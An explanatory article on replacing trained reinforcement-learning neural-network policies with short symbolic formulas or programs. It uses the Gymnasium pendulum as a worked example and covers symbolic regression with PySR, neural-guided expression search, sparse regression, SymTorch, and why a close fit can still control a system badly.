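# Replicating reinforcement-learning policies as formulas and programs

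## What it means to write a trained policy as a formula or a program

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The agent, which is the software that makes the decisions, acts in an environment, usually a simulation, and receives a number called the reward after each action. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. In most current work the agent chooses its actions with a neural network, and nobody can tell what the network will do next by reading its many thousands of parameters. Researchers have therefore tried to replace the trained network with a mathematical formula or program, only a line or two long, that controls the same system about as well.

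### One task in full: the pendulum

A rigid rod hangs from a pivot, and a motor has to swing it upright and keep it there. The standard version of this task is *Pendulum*, from the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium, a free library of test tasks for reinforcement learning. The task is small enough to describe completely.

At each step the agent observes a *state* of three numbers: the cosine and sine of the rod's angle $\theta$, and the angular velocity $\omega$, which stays between −8 and 8. The angle is zero when the rod points straight up. The cosine and sine are more convenient inputs than $\theta$ because they change smoothly as the rod passes through the bottom, where $\theta$ jumps from $\pi$ to $-\pi$.

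The *action* is a single number, the torque $a$, between −2 and 2 newton-metres. With the default rod (one metre, one kilogram), gravity's torque on the rod when it is horizontal is 2.5 times the motor's maximum. The motor therefore can't lift the rod directly from rest at the bottom, and has to rock it back and forth until it has enough speed to go over the top.

The reward at each step is a penalty:

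$$r = -(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\omega^2 + 0.001\,a^2)$$

The reward reaches zero only when the rod stands upright and motionless with the motor off, and its worst value is about −16.3. One complete run, an *episode*, starts from a random angle with a velocity between −1 and 1 and lasts 200 steps. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) reports a step length of 0.05 seconds for the usual implementation, so an episode covers ten seconds of simulated time.

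The *return* is the total reward over one episode. Training algorithms usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ a little below 1, but the scores below are plain sums. A rod that hangs still for all 200 steps scores about −1,974. Good networks average about −150, roughly the total for fifteen steps at the bottom. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression*, list averages for seven network-training algorithms that range from −145.49 to −201.57, with five of the seven between −154 and −161. No controller can average zero, because nearly every episode begins with the rod away from upright. Episodes that start near the top score much higher than those that start near the bottom, so a gap of three or four points between two averages is weak evidence that one controller is better.

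A *policy* is the rule that maps the state to the action. Some definitions are wider. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) lets a policy depend on the whole history of observations, so a program can, for instance, subtract the previous sensor reading from the latest one to estimate how fast the reading is changing.

### The same rule as a network and as a formula

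A neural-network policy computes the action in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with these outputs. For the pendulum, a network of ordinary size, with two hidden layers of 256 units each, has 67,073 adjustable numbers. A network being copied is called the *teacher*, and training a simpler model to reproduce its outputs is called *distillation*.

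A *symbolic policy* is a policy in the form of a short expression or program. Guo and colleagues give this one for the pendulum:

$$a = -(4.27\cos\theta + 0.62)(1.9\sin\theta + 0.42\,\omega)$$

If the rod is at rest 0.1 radians (about six degrees) from upright, the formula gives −0.92, a push back towards the top. A reader can check this with a pocket calculator. The formula's average return is −151.72, in the same range as the networks' returns.

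A search algorithm represents a formula like this as an *expression tree*. The minus sign is at the root. Below it, a multiplication joins two branches, one for each bracket, and each bracket splits further at its plus sign and its products until every branch ends in an input or a constant. *Complexity* is the size of the tree, which here is fourteen (seven operators, four constants and three inputs). Papers measure complexity differently, so a complexity of ten in one may not mean the same as a complexity of ten in another. Cyranka and colleagues limit only the number of operators, so by their count this formula would have a complexity of seven. Kubalík, Žegklitz and colleagues (2019), in *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit the depth of each tree and the number of trees that the algorithm may add together.

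The *operator set* is the list of operations that may appear in the tree. Guo and colleagues allow sums, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential and logarithm. Cyranka and colleagues used only basic arithmetic, after a trial with functions such as the hyperbolic tangent produced longer formulas with comparable returns. How much the choice matters depends on the inputs. The pendulum formula above needs only arithmetic because the simulator provides the cosine and sine of the angle. If the agent observed the raw angle, a search without trigonometric functions would have to approximate them with a longer expression.

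*Symbolic regression* searches for both the form and the constants of an expression that fits data. Suppose the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 go with the outputs 1, 2, 5 and 10. Ordinary linear regression assumes a straight line, finds the best constants, and returns $3x$, which is off by one at every point. Symbolic regression can also change the form, so it can return $x^2 + 1$, which is exact. When it is used to copy a policy, the inputs are states and the outputs are the teacher's actions. The classic search method, genetic programming, keeps a population of expression trees, alters them at random (for example, by replacing a plus with a times or swapping a branch), and builds the next generation from the ones that fit best.

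Programs can express things that a single formula handles awkwardly, especially branching. A *domain-specific language* is a small programming language that limits what the search may produce. One for the pendulum might contain constants, the three inputs, addition, multiplication, comparison and if-then-else. It could express this rule: if $\cos\theta > 0.9$, apply $-10\sin\theta - 2\omega$; otherwise, if $\omega > 0$, apply 2, else apply −2. This untuned example pushes in the direction of motion until the rod is nearly upright, then applies a torque meant to hold it there. The language has no loops or file access, so the search never considers programs that use them.

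*Program synthesis* is the automatic search for a program, in a given language, that meets a specification or scores well. Given the specification "output the larger of $a$ and $b$", a synthesiser might return "if $a > b$ then $a$ else $b$". Control tasks rarely have such a precise specification, so the search aims for a high return or agreement with a teacher.

### Copying the actions, matching the return, explaining the network

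Papers often describe all of this as making a policy interpretable. "Interpretable" covers three separate aims, and a method can achieve one without achieving the others.

*Fidelity* is how closely the symbolic policy's actions match the teacher's on a stated set of states. For the pendulum, it could be the average squared difference in torque over ten thousand recorded states. Verma and colleagues sum the distance between the program's action and the network's over a set of observation histories. The choice of states matters because a formula can match the teacher almost perfectly on the states the teacher usually visits and be far off everywhere else.

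Matching the teacher's return is less strict than matching its actions, because a formula can act differently and still score as well. For example, when a rod hangs motionless at the bottom, the task is symmetrical, so a first push to the left is as good as a first push to the right. If the teacher always starts left and the formula always starts right, with mirrored pushes from then on, their actions differ by as much as four newton-metres but they earn the same return. This goal doesn't require a teacher, and Guo and colleagues learn their formulas from reward alone.

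Explaining a network's internal computation would mean saying what its units respond to and how their outputs combine into an action. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, attribute the poor interpretability of deep reinforcement learning to the difficulty of identifying how a model's control logic relates to its network structure. A symbolic copy does not remove that difficulty. Two sorting programs can return the same list for every input while one swaps neighbouring items and the other merges sorted halves, and their outputs alone cannot show which is which. Similarly, a formula that agreed with a network on every state would describe the function the network computes without showing how the network computes it.

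Symbolic-policy methods try to copy a trained network's actions or match its return, and many combine the two aims. Verma and colleagues want the program with the highest return, but they search for one that stays close to the network because they consider distance from the network a simpler objective than reward summed over a long run. Cyranka and colleagues fit formulas to a network's actions, then adjust the constants to raise the return. This adjustment can improve the controller while making it behave less like the original network. A formula therefore explains its own behaviour, and explains the network's behaviour only to the extent that it reproduces it.

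### Why anyone wants a formula

The most obvious reason to write a policy as a formula is that people can read it. For cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, Guo and colleagues report the policy $a = 17.17\,s_3 + 1.2\,s_4$, where $s_3$ is the pole's angle and $s_4$ its angular velocity. The policy pushes the cart in the direction the pole is falling and ignores the cart's position and speed. Learning this about a network would take experiments. But not every formula is easy to read. For one joint of a two-legged walker, the same method produced a fraction whose denominator alone mixes four inputs, and it is hard to say what a reader learns from it.

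Another reason to write a policy as a formula is to make it easier to prove things about the system it controls. A simulator is a rule $s_{k+1} = F(s_k, a_k)$ that gives the next state from the current state and action. Substituting the formula $\pi(s_k)$ for the action turns the controlled system into one explicit equation, $s_{k+1} = F(s_k, \pi(s_k))$. A mathematician can then ask whether the rod always settles upright, or whether some starting positions lead it to circle forever. Such proofs are also possible for networks (Cyranka and colleagues proved that a pendulum under a deep network has a periodic orbit), but short expressions are easier to work with. The proofs may reveal unwelcome behavior, and in the same study, simple formulas had more long-lasting bad trajectories than the networks did.

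The pendulum formula also needs far less computation than the 256-unit network described above. It takes seven arithmetic operations per step, whereas the network takes about 66,000 multiplications, a difference that could matter on a cheap microcontroller.

These motives are older than the current wave of papers. Some earlier researchers used genetic programming to fit formulas to *value functions* they already had (a value function gives the expected return from each state). In 2019, Kubalík and colleagues evolved the value function itself as a formula. Their controller tries candidate actions in a model of the system and picks the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. Verma and colleagues had written policies as programs for a simulated racing car in 2018. *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) searched for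 the policy's formula directly by its reward and tested the results on eight benchmark tasks.

### The other test tasks

Besides the pendulum, three tasks recur. They differ mainly in how many numbers the policy takes as input and how many it outputs. Each output number, such as the torque at one joint, is an *action dimension*.

| Task | Inputs | Action dimensions | Step limit | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
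| Pendulum | 3 | 1 | 200 | Swing a rod up and hold it |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 1 | 500 | Keep a pole balanced on a cart |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 1,000 | Hop forward on one leg |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 4 | 1,600 | Walk forward on two legs |

In the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the inputs are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent pushes left or right with a fixed force and earns one point per step. The episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Researchers working on formulas tend to use a variant by Ian Danforth in which the force can take any value within a range, because a formula produces a number rather than a choice between two directions. The swing-up task that Cyranka and colleagues study is harder still, because the controller must bring the pole upright and then keep it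 there.

The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* is a two-dimensional, one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot. A policy receives five positions and six velocities and outputs the torques at three hinges. It earns a point for every step the figure stays healthy, plus a reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends if the torso sinks below a height of 0.7 or leans more than 0.2 radians.

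In the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker*, a two-legged robot receives the angle and speeds of its hull, the positions and speeds of its joints, a signal from each leg that touches the ground, and ten range readings of the terrain ahead. It controls the motors at its hips and knees. The robot earns a little over 300 points for moving forward to the far end and loses 100 if it falls. It solves the task if it scores 300 points within 1,600 steps.

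Scores for tasks with the same name are not always comparable. Every network in the comparison by Guo and colleagues scores 1,000 on cart-pole, twice the maximum in the 500-step version. They also used a version of Hopper built for a different physics simulator, PyBullet, so their formulas include a fourteenth input, while the Hopper in the table has only eleven. Their formula's return of 2,442 on that version therefore can't be compared with Gymnasium's reward threshold of 3,800 for its own Hopper.

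## Fitting a formula to the network's actions

The most direct way to turn a trained network into a formula is to treat the job as curve fitting. For the pendulum, a researcher runs the teacher for 50 episodes and records the state at every step, which gives 10,000 states. Next to each state $s_i$ goes the torque $\pi_T(s_i)$ that the teacher applied there. (Some teachers add random noise to their actions. The sensible label is then the average action, because no formula can predict the noise.) A symbolic-regression program searches for an expression $f$ with a low mean squared error:

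$$L(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(s_i) - \pi_T(s_i)\bigr)^2$$

The program keeps the most accurate expression it has found at each level of complexity, and at the end a person or a rule picks one from this list.

Once the states are recorded, the procedure uses neither the reward nor the simulator. Testing a candidate formula takes at most one pass over 10,000 rows, so a search can test a great many. The drawback is that a formula with a small error can still control the pendulum badly, as the next section discusses.

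Clipping the formula's output to the motor's limits before comparing it with the teacher's action avoids counting differences that have no effect on the motor. With the rod at rest 45 degrees from upright, the pendulum formula of Guo and colleagues gives −4.89, which the simulator clips to −2. If the teacher also applied −2, the two controllers did the same thing, but without clipping the error above would be 8.4.

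### Evolving a population of expressions

PySR is an open-source library that uses genetic programming for symbolic regression. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes its search as a loop that evolves, simplifies and optimises expressions in several populations at once. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) summarises the steps, and PySR's *API Reference* lists the current default settings.

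The search begins with 31 separate populations of 27 expressions each. Nearly all of these early expressions are useless. For the pendulum, one might be $\omega \cdot \omega + 0.7$ and another $\cos\theta - \sin\theta$. The algorithm then draws 15 expressions at random from one population and ranks them by fitness, which combines error and complexity. The fittest wins this tournament with probability 0.982. If it loses, the next fittest gets the same chance, and so on down the ranking, so a slightly worse expression occasionally wins.

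The algorithm copies the winner and changes the copy at random. With the default weights, about half of these mutations rotate the tree, which turns $(\cos\theta + \omega) \cdot 2$ into $\cos\theta + \omega \cdot 2$. About 29 percent add a node and 10 percent delete one. Rarer mutations swap one operator for another, switch a branch to a different input, or slightly change a constant. In 2.6 percent of steps, the algorithm instead exchanges branches between two expressions, which is called crossover. It may then reject the new expression, with a probability that depends on its fitness.

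After many tournaments, the algorithm simplifies some expressions, for example by rewriting $x + x + x$ as $3x$, and fits the constants of others. Suppose a mutation produces $1.0\sin\theta + 1.0\,\omega$ when a good controller would be $-8\sin\theta - 2\omega$. The form is right, but the error is so large that, without fitting, the expression would soon lose a tournament and be discarded. PySR therefore passes 14 percent of the expressions per iteration, by default, to BFGS, a standard numerical method that repeatedly adjusts all the constants together to reduce the error.

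Derner, Kubalík and colleagues (2019), in *Constructing Parsimonious Analytic Models for Dynamic Systems via Symbolic Regression*, fitted models of how robots move, not policies. They wrote each model as a weighted sum of evolved terms and set the weights by least squares. When they allowed only one term, the error was higher, mainly because evolution then had to find every constant inside it. Results also varied between runs because each used a different sequence of random numbers, so they reported the median over 30 runs. The same variation is a reason to run the search more than once when fitting a policy.

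The populations occasionally exchange members, which spreads good expressions from one to the others. PySR also updates its list of the best expression at each complexity. A heavy fixed penalty on complexity would leave mostly tiny expressions in the populations, so PySR sets this penalty to zero by default. It instead penalizes expressions more when their complexity is common in the search, which keeps it exploring expressions of all sizes.

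PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data* gives a small example of the resulting list. The data are 100 points with five inputs, and the true rule is $y = 2.5382\cos x_3 + x_0^2 - 0.5$. The best constant has a loss of 42.4. At complexity 3 the search finds $x_0^2$, which lowers the loss to 3.4. Adding a constant at complexity 5 hardly helps. Adding the cosine at complexity 6 lowers the loss to 1.4, and multiplying the cosine by a constant lowers the loss to 0.25. At complexity 10 the formula is complete and the loss is zero. The run takes 40 iterations, with hundreds of thousands of mutations and evaluations.

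### Choosing one formula from the list

A list of errors from a neural network rarely ends at zero, because the network doesn't compute a short formula exactly. The error keeps creeping down as the formulas grow, and somebody has to decide where to stop. One way is to add a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of complexity and take the formula with the lowest total:

$$J(f) = L(f) + \lambda\, C(f)$$

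Here is an imaginary list for the pendulum. The letters $c$ and $s$ stand for $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, each $k$ is a fitted constant, and the errors are in squared newton-metres. Bold type marks the lowest total for each penalty.

| Complexity | Formula | Error | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.01 | Total, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $k$ | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.201 |
| 3 | $k s$ | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.13 | 1.103 |
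| 5 | $k c\,\omega$ | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.705 |
| 7 | $k c\,(s + \omega)$ | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 0.507 |
| 9 | $c\,(k_1 s + k_2\omega)$ | 0.18 | **1.08** | 0.27 | 0.189 |
| 11 | $(c + k_3)(k_1 s + k_2\omega)$ | 0.08 | 1.18 | **0.19** | 0.091 |
| 17 | the same, plus a correction | 0.06 | 1.76 | 0.23 | 0.077 |
| 25 | the same, plus more corrections | 0.05 | 2.55 | 0.30 | **0.075** |

The three penalties select complexities of 9, 11 and 25. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$ would select the constant, a controller that never reacts to anything. Every penalty between about 0.0033 and 0.05 selects complexity 11, and this fifteen-fold range is a decent sign that the formula sits at a natural break in the list.

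PySR doesn't ask for $\lambda$ at this point. It computes a score for each formula from the relative drop in error since the previous entry:

$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\ln(L_j / L_{j-1})}{C_j - C_{j-1}}$$

The user can choose among three selection rules. "Accuracy" selects the formula with the lowest error, here complexity 25. "Score" selects the one with the highest score, here complexity 9, which scores 0.51 against 0.41 for complexity 11. The default, "best", selects the highest score among formulas whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest. In the table that limit is 0.075, and the error at complexity 11 is just above it, so the rule selects complexity 17. None of the rules selects complexity 11, which a person looking at the table would probably choose, so it helps to read the whole list before accepting the automatic pick.

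This happened in an experiment by Tan and colleagues, who asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to do arithmetic and fitted formulas to its answers. For addition, multiplication and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the correct formula was on the list, but the score rule picked a longer one each time. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms as systematic errors by the language model. That may be right, but the score rule could also have introduced them.

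Complexity itself depends on how the search happens to write a rule. The formula by Guo and colleagues has a complexity of fourteen. If one divides the first bracket by 4.27 and multiplies the second by −4.27, it becomes

$$a = (\cos\theta + 0.145)(-8.11\sin\theta - 1.79\,\omega),$$

which gives the same torque in every state, up to rounding, and has a complexity of eleven.

### Letting a network write the expression

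Genetic programming changes expressions blindly and relies on selection to keep the good ones. Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Symbolic Regression*, trained a neural network to propose expressions instead. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries information forward from each step to the next, and it writes an expression one symbol, or *token*, at a time. The complexity-11 formula above would come out as

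$$\times,\; +,\; \cos\theta,\; k,\; +,\; \times,\; k,\; \sin\theta,\; \times,\; k,\; \omega$$

The order runs down the expression tree, left branch first. Since $\times$ and $+$ always take two arguments and an input takes none, the sequence determines the tree without brackets. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its library, and the algorithm draws one according to those probabilities. The network takes the parent and sibling of the empty position as input, because the previous token may be several branches away in the tree.

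When the tree is complete, BFGS fits the constants, and the expression receives a reward between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + \text{NRMSE}}$$

NRMSE is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the labels. In the imaginary pendulum list, the constant gets a reward of 0.5 and the complexity-11 formula gets about 0.79. Training then raises the probability of the choices that led to high rewards. This is reinforcement learning in which the actions are tokens and the reward measures how well the formula fits the data. The same kind of generator can also learn from a policy's return, which a later section covers.

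Standard training of this sort raises the average reward of a batch of expressions, but the user wants only one excellent expression. Petersen and colleagues therefore update the network using only the top fraction of each batch, a method they call a risk-seeking policy gradient. It rediscovered $\sqrt{x}$ without a square-root operator in 96 percent of runs, compared with 5 percent for the standard objective.

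Generating expressions token by token also makes it easy to enforce rules about which expressions are allowed. If a token would break a rule, for example by taking the logarithm of an exponential, the algorithm sets its probability to zero and never generates the expression. Genetic programming has to create offspring before it can discard those that break a rule, and this reduced performance in the experiments by Petersen and colleagues.

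In 100 runs on each of twelve standard formulas, the method recovered the exact formula 83.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 73.9 percent for Eureqa, a commercial program, and 60.1 percent for an ordinary genetic-programming library. It did worse than Eureqa on $\log(x+1) + \log(x^2+1)$, succeeding in 35 percent of runs to Eureqa's 85 percent, and no method recovered $x^4 - x^3 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2 - y$ in any run. The comparison didn't include PySR, so it doesn't show that neural-guided search beats current genetic-programming tools.

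This result also may not apply to policies, because a method that is better at finding hidden formulas isn't necessarily better at approximating networks. The benchmark counts exact recoveries, which requires that an exact short formula exists. A network's policy usually has no such formula, so the useful measure is how low the error gets at each level of complexity.

### Picking terms from a fixed list

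Sparse regression does away with the search over forms. The user writes down candidate terms $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ in advance, and the algorithm only decides how much of each to include. For the pendulum, the list could hold a constant, the three inputs, and all their squares and pairwise products, ten terms in total. One common version, LASSO, minimises

$$\sum_i \Bigl(\pi_T(s_i) - \sum_j \beta_j \phi_j(s_i)\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

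The penalty on absolute values drives many of the weights $\beta_j$ to exactly zero, and those terms drop out of the formula. The pendulum formula by Guo and colleagues is within reach of this method, because multiplying out its brackets gives

$$a = -8.11\cos\theta\sin\theta - 1.79\,\omega\cos\theta - 1.18\sin\theta - 0.26\,\omega,$$

which needs four of the ten terms. (One term on the list is redundant. Since $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$, the constant and the two squares can stand in for one another, and the user should remove one of them.)

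The calculation is fast, and apart from such redundancies it gives the same answer every time, whereas genetic programming and neural-guided search can give different answers on different runs. But it fits only the weights in front of the terms on the list. If matching the teacher's behaviour requires $\tanh(0.5\,\theta^2)$, somebody has to add that term, including the 0.5. The multiplied-out formula is also harder to read. The version with brackets shows that one factor changes sign near the horizontal and flips the sign of the whole action, which is hard to see in the sum of four terms.

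### A robot arm with a smoother controller

Kubalík, Alibekov and Babuška (2017), in *Optimal control via reinforcement learning with symbolic policy approximation*, evolved the terms of a formula and then chose among them with LASSO. This was two years before the work on value functions in the previous section, and they knew of no earlier use of symbolic regression to approximate a policy in reinforcement learning.

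They simulated a one-joint robot arm whose motor has to bring it to a target angle against gravity and hold it there. The state is the angle $\alpha$ and the angular velocity $\dot\alpha$, and the action is a voltage between −10 and 10. Their teacher was a table of voltages rather than a neural network. To build it, they laid a 19-by-19 grid over the states, calculated the value function, and stored the best voltage at each of the 361 points. The controller interpolated between grid points.

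This numerical policy worked, but the voltage chattered (oscillated rapidly) on the way to the target. The best voltage is at one limit in some states and at the other limit in others, with a steep slope in between. Interpolation left ripples on that slope, and the voltage followed them as the arm crossed the slope.

Kubalík and colleagues then fitted a formula to samples of the interpolated policy. They used only samples from the slope and its edges and clipped the formula to the voltage limits, so the search spent no effort on the flat regions. They gave an error at the target state ten times the normal weight, because a wrong voltage there makes the arm settle at the wrong angle. For a target of −0.70 radians, one result was

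$$u = \operatorname{sat}\bigl(-21.53\,\alpha - 2.05\,\dot\alpha - 12.86\sin(\alpha + 0.58) - 18.97\bigr)$$

where sat clips the voltage to the range from −10 to 10. A control engineer would recognise most of this. The terms in $\alpha$ and $\dot\alpha$ form a proportional-derivative controller, a textbook design that pushes back in proportion to the position error and the speed. The sine term bends that straight-line law slightly. The formulas for the two other target angles have the same structure with different corrections.

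Each policy ran in one hundred simulations at each of the three target angles. The formula's average return was −342.37 and the interpolated policy's was −342.33, and both had an average angle error of 0.20 radians. A third controller, which tried every candidate voltage at each step, did slightly worse, with a return of −343.77 and an error of 0.24 radians. In the plotted run, the formula eliminated the chattering.

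The evidence for smoother control is weaker than the evidence for an equal return. Kubalík and colleagues show the smoothness in plots but don't quantify it, and they selected the formulas by hand from repeated runs. The return couldn't have measured the difference directly, because their reward depends only on the angle and doesn't penalize a jittery voltage. Still, the mechanism is convincing. A short formula can't reproduce hundreds of small ripples, so it copied only the slope, which made its control smoother than the network's.

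### What to decide before the search

Both the robot-arm formulas and the pendulum formulas depend on choices the researcher makes before the search begins. The most visible is the set of operators a formula can use. Kubalík and colleagues allowed addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine, square and hyperbolic tangent. Derner and colleagues recommend a broad set if the researcher knows nothing about the answer, and otherwise a narrower one to speed up the search.

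People also restrict how operators combine. Petersen and colleagues forbid one trigonometric function inside another because, they say, such nesting hardly ever appears in science. But one of the robot-arm formulas contains $\sin(\sin\alpha + 51.60)$, so a rule that makes sense for laws of physics can exclude a good controller. The argument for the restriction is that it keeps formulas readable. Tan and colleagues point out that $\sin(\sin x)$ has the same complexity as $x + 2$ when every node counts as one, and their library by default counts each sine or exponential as three.

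Division and logarithms are undefined for some inputs. Many genetic-programming systems use "protected" versions, which return a fixed value, such as 1, when the denominator is zero, and take the logarithm of the absolute value. Protection keeps the search running and retains expressions that would otherwise fail on only a few states. But the program then computes something different from the written formula, with a sudden jump near zero. PySR is stricter and gives an infinite loss to any expression it cannot evaluate on the data. This only tests the recorded states, so a denominator can be far from zero at all 10,000 of them and still be zero at the next state the pendulum reaches. The formula selected by the score rule for Llama's temperature conversions divides by $x - 51.87$, so the size of its output grows without bound as the temperature approaches 51.87 degrees. For a controller, the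 safest choice is to leave division out unless the fit is clearly worse without it.

A limit on complexity keeps the formula readable and stops the search from fitting chance patterns in the data. The default maximum in PySR is 30, the same as the longest expression in the experiments by Petersen and colleagues. But a limit that is too low can exclude a much better formula. In one list from Tan and colleagues, for a force that falls with the square of distance, the loss falls only from 0.0888 at complexity 1 to 0.0843 at complexity 10. It then drops to 0.0128 at complexity 18 and stays about there. Someone who stopped the search at 10 would have seen little sign that a better formula existed.

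Scaling the inputs makes the constants easier to find. The pendulum's inputs are small enough not to need scaling, but an input in the thousands can need a constant as small as 0.001. With PySR's default settings, a single mutation changes a constant by a factor of at most 1.129, so getting from 1 to 0.001 by mutation alone would take at least 57 mutations in the right direction. Constant fitting usually finds the value sooner, but only for expressions that survive until it is applied. Dividing each input by its typical size avoids the problem, but the reader then has to convert the formula back to ordinary units. If the scaling also subtracts an average, it adds a constant for each input.

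When an action has several dimensions, the usual approach is to fit one formula for each. Derner and colleagues ran a separate search for every output because their algorithms can model only one at a time, and Tan and colleagues do the same. Hopper would need three formulas and BipedalWalker four. This makes each search simpler and lets a reader study one joint at a time. But if the hip and the knee both depend on the same combination of inputs, each search has to find it separately, and the two results may differ.

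Discrete actions require a different label. In the standard cart-pole task, a typical teacher gives a probability $p$ of pushing right. One can fit the action it chose, coded as −1 or 1, and PySR includes several loss functions for this kind of classification. But this loses information, because a push to the right is labeled 1 whether $p$ was 0.51 or 0.97. Fitting the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, keeps the difference. The two labels become 0.04 and 3.48, and the cart is pushed right whenever the formula is positive. Log-odds also suit a formula better than probabilities do, because they can take any value rather than only those between 0 and 1. However, they exaggerate differences between extreme probabilities. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 have log-odds of 4.6 and 9.2, and the search may favor formulas that reproduce this gap even though it never changes the action. Capping the labels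 at, say, 4 in either direction solves this. With more than two actions, one can fit a formula for each and take the action with the highest output.

### SymTorch and larger networks

Much of the practical work consists of recording a network's inputs and outputs, moving them from the graphics card to the processor that runs the search, and putting the finished formula in the network's place. SymTorch, a library that Tan and colleagues released in 2026, automates these steps for PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. The user wraps a network, or any part of one, and passes data through it. SymTorch stores the inputs and outputs, calls PySR once for each output, and can then replace what was wrapped with the chosen formulas. The rest of the network can continue training. SymTorch can also fit a formula only near one input, such as a pendulum's upright position.

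Tan and colleagues did not try SymTorch on a reinforcement-learning policy, but their examples show when a network yields a clean formula. In one, they trained two identical networks on ten temperature readings from a rod that obeys the heat equation. They also penalized one network during training for violating the equation and its boundary conditions. SymTorch extracted the correct solution from the penalized network, with constants accurate to two decimal places. It couldn't extract the solution from the other network because that network had not learned it.

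Something similar happened with networks that predict how particles move by passing messages between them. If training goes well, the messages correspond to forces. When the design limited each message to two numbers, matching the two spatial dimensions, PySR recovered the form of all four force laws tested. When messages had 100 numbers and no pressure to be simple, it recovered only some of the laws, although the two designs predicted the motion about equally well. Tan and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Vafa and colleagues, in which a network predicted planetary orbits accurately, but symbolic regression on its predictions gave different, incorrect laws of gravity for different samples. A network can therefore be good at its task without containing a short formula. This matters for policies because ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a network for its return, not for simplicity.

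The largest network they tried was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 28 layers. In three of the layers, they replaced the multilayer perceptron, a small network within each layer, with formulas. Each perceptron takes 1,536 inputs, far too many for PySR, whose documentation says symbolic regression works best on low-dimensional data. So they first compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8 using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. That left 24 formulas to fit, eight per layer, and the fitting took seven to eight hours on a laptop-class chip.

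The modified model processed text 8.3 percent faster, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, rose from 10.62 to 13.76. Compression accounts for 3.11 points of the 3.14-point increase. The formulas did help, since bypassing the same three parts raised perplexity by 6.97. But their small error is measured against the compressed network, which was already much worse than the original. Tan and colleagues concede that this trade of accuracy for speed may not compete with established ways of speeding up language models, and they tested it only on the kind of text they had used for the fitting.

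## Why a close fit can still control badly, and how to repair it

A formula can closely match a network's recorded actions and still fail when it controls the system. Landajuela and colleagues measured the extent of this failure in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* by fitting formulas to data from well-trained networks and then running each formula on its task. These formulas served as a baseline for their own method.

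| Task | Return of the fitted formula | Return of good networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 212 | 1,000 |
| Pendulum | −1,207 | about −155 |
| Hopper | 47 | over 2,000 |
| BipedalWalker | −111 | about 310 |

The pendulum score is as bad as leaving the rod at the bottom for 122 of the 200 steps. BipedalWalker loses 100 points for a fall, so the robot that scored −111 probably fell before making much progress. The one exception was MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. But its score belongs to a formula from an earlier paper, so it is poor evidence for the fitting procedure.

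Two problems can produce scores like these. One is *distribution shift*, in which the formula reaches states that the recordings hardly cover. The other is *objective mismatch*, in which the search minimises error against the teacher, even though a small error does not guarantee a high return.

### A system with one number

Suppose the state is a single number $x$, the action is $u$, and the next state is

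$$x' = 1.1x + u$$

The goal is to keep $x$ near zero. Without control, $x$ grows by 10 percent a step. The teacher applies $u = -0.12x$, which gives $x' = 0.98x$, so $x$ shrinks by 2 percent a step. A copy applies $u = -0.09x$. Its error is a quarter of the teacher's action, so its squared error is about 6 percent of the squared action, and it explains the other 94 percent. Most people would accept that as a good fit. But the copy gives $x' = 1.01x$, so $x$ grows by 1 percent a step. Starting from $x = 1$, after 200 steps $x$ is 0.018 under the teacher and 7.3 under the copy.

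(A real search would find −0.12 here, because the teacher's rule is itself a short formula. The weaker copy stands in for the compromise a short formula makes with a network that has no exact short form.)

### Distribution shift

The teacher's recorded states all lie between 0.018 and 1, but the copy ends up at 7.3. The copy's mean squared error is about a hundred times as large on the states it visits itself as on the teacher's states, so the fitting error greatly understates the copy's error when it runs on its own.

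This example is mild because the copy is wrong by the same proportion everywhere. Formulas often become less accurate away from the data. Suppose the search had added a term $0.01x^3$. On the teacher's states, this changes the action by at most 0.01, which hardly affects the fit. At $x = 7.3$, it adds 3.9, where the teacher's whole action would be −0.88.

The pendulum has the same problem. A teacher can average −150 only if the rod is near upright for most of the episode, so most of the recorded states are near the top. A formula that fits those states but gets the swing-up slightly wrong will have a low average error. Under its control, the rod may still spend the whole episode in the lower half of the circle, where the formula was fitted to few examples.

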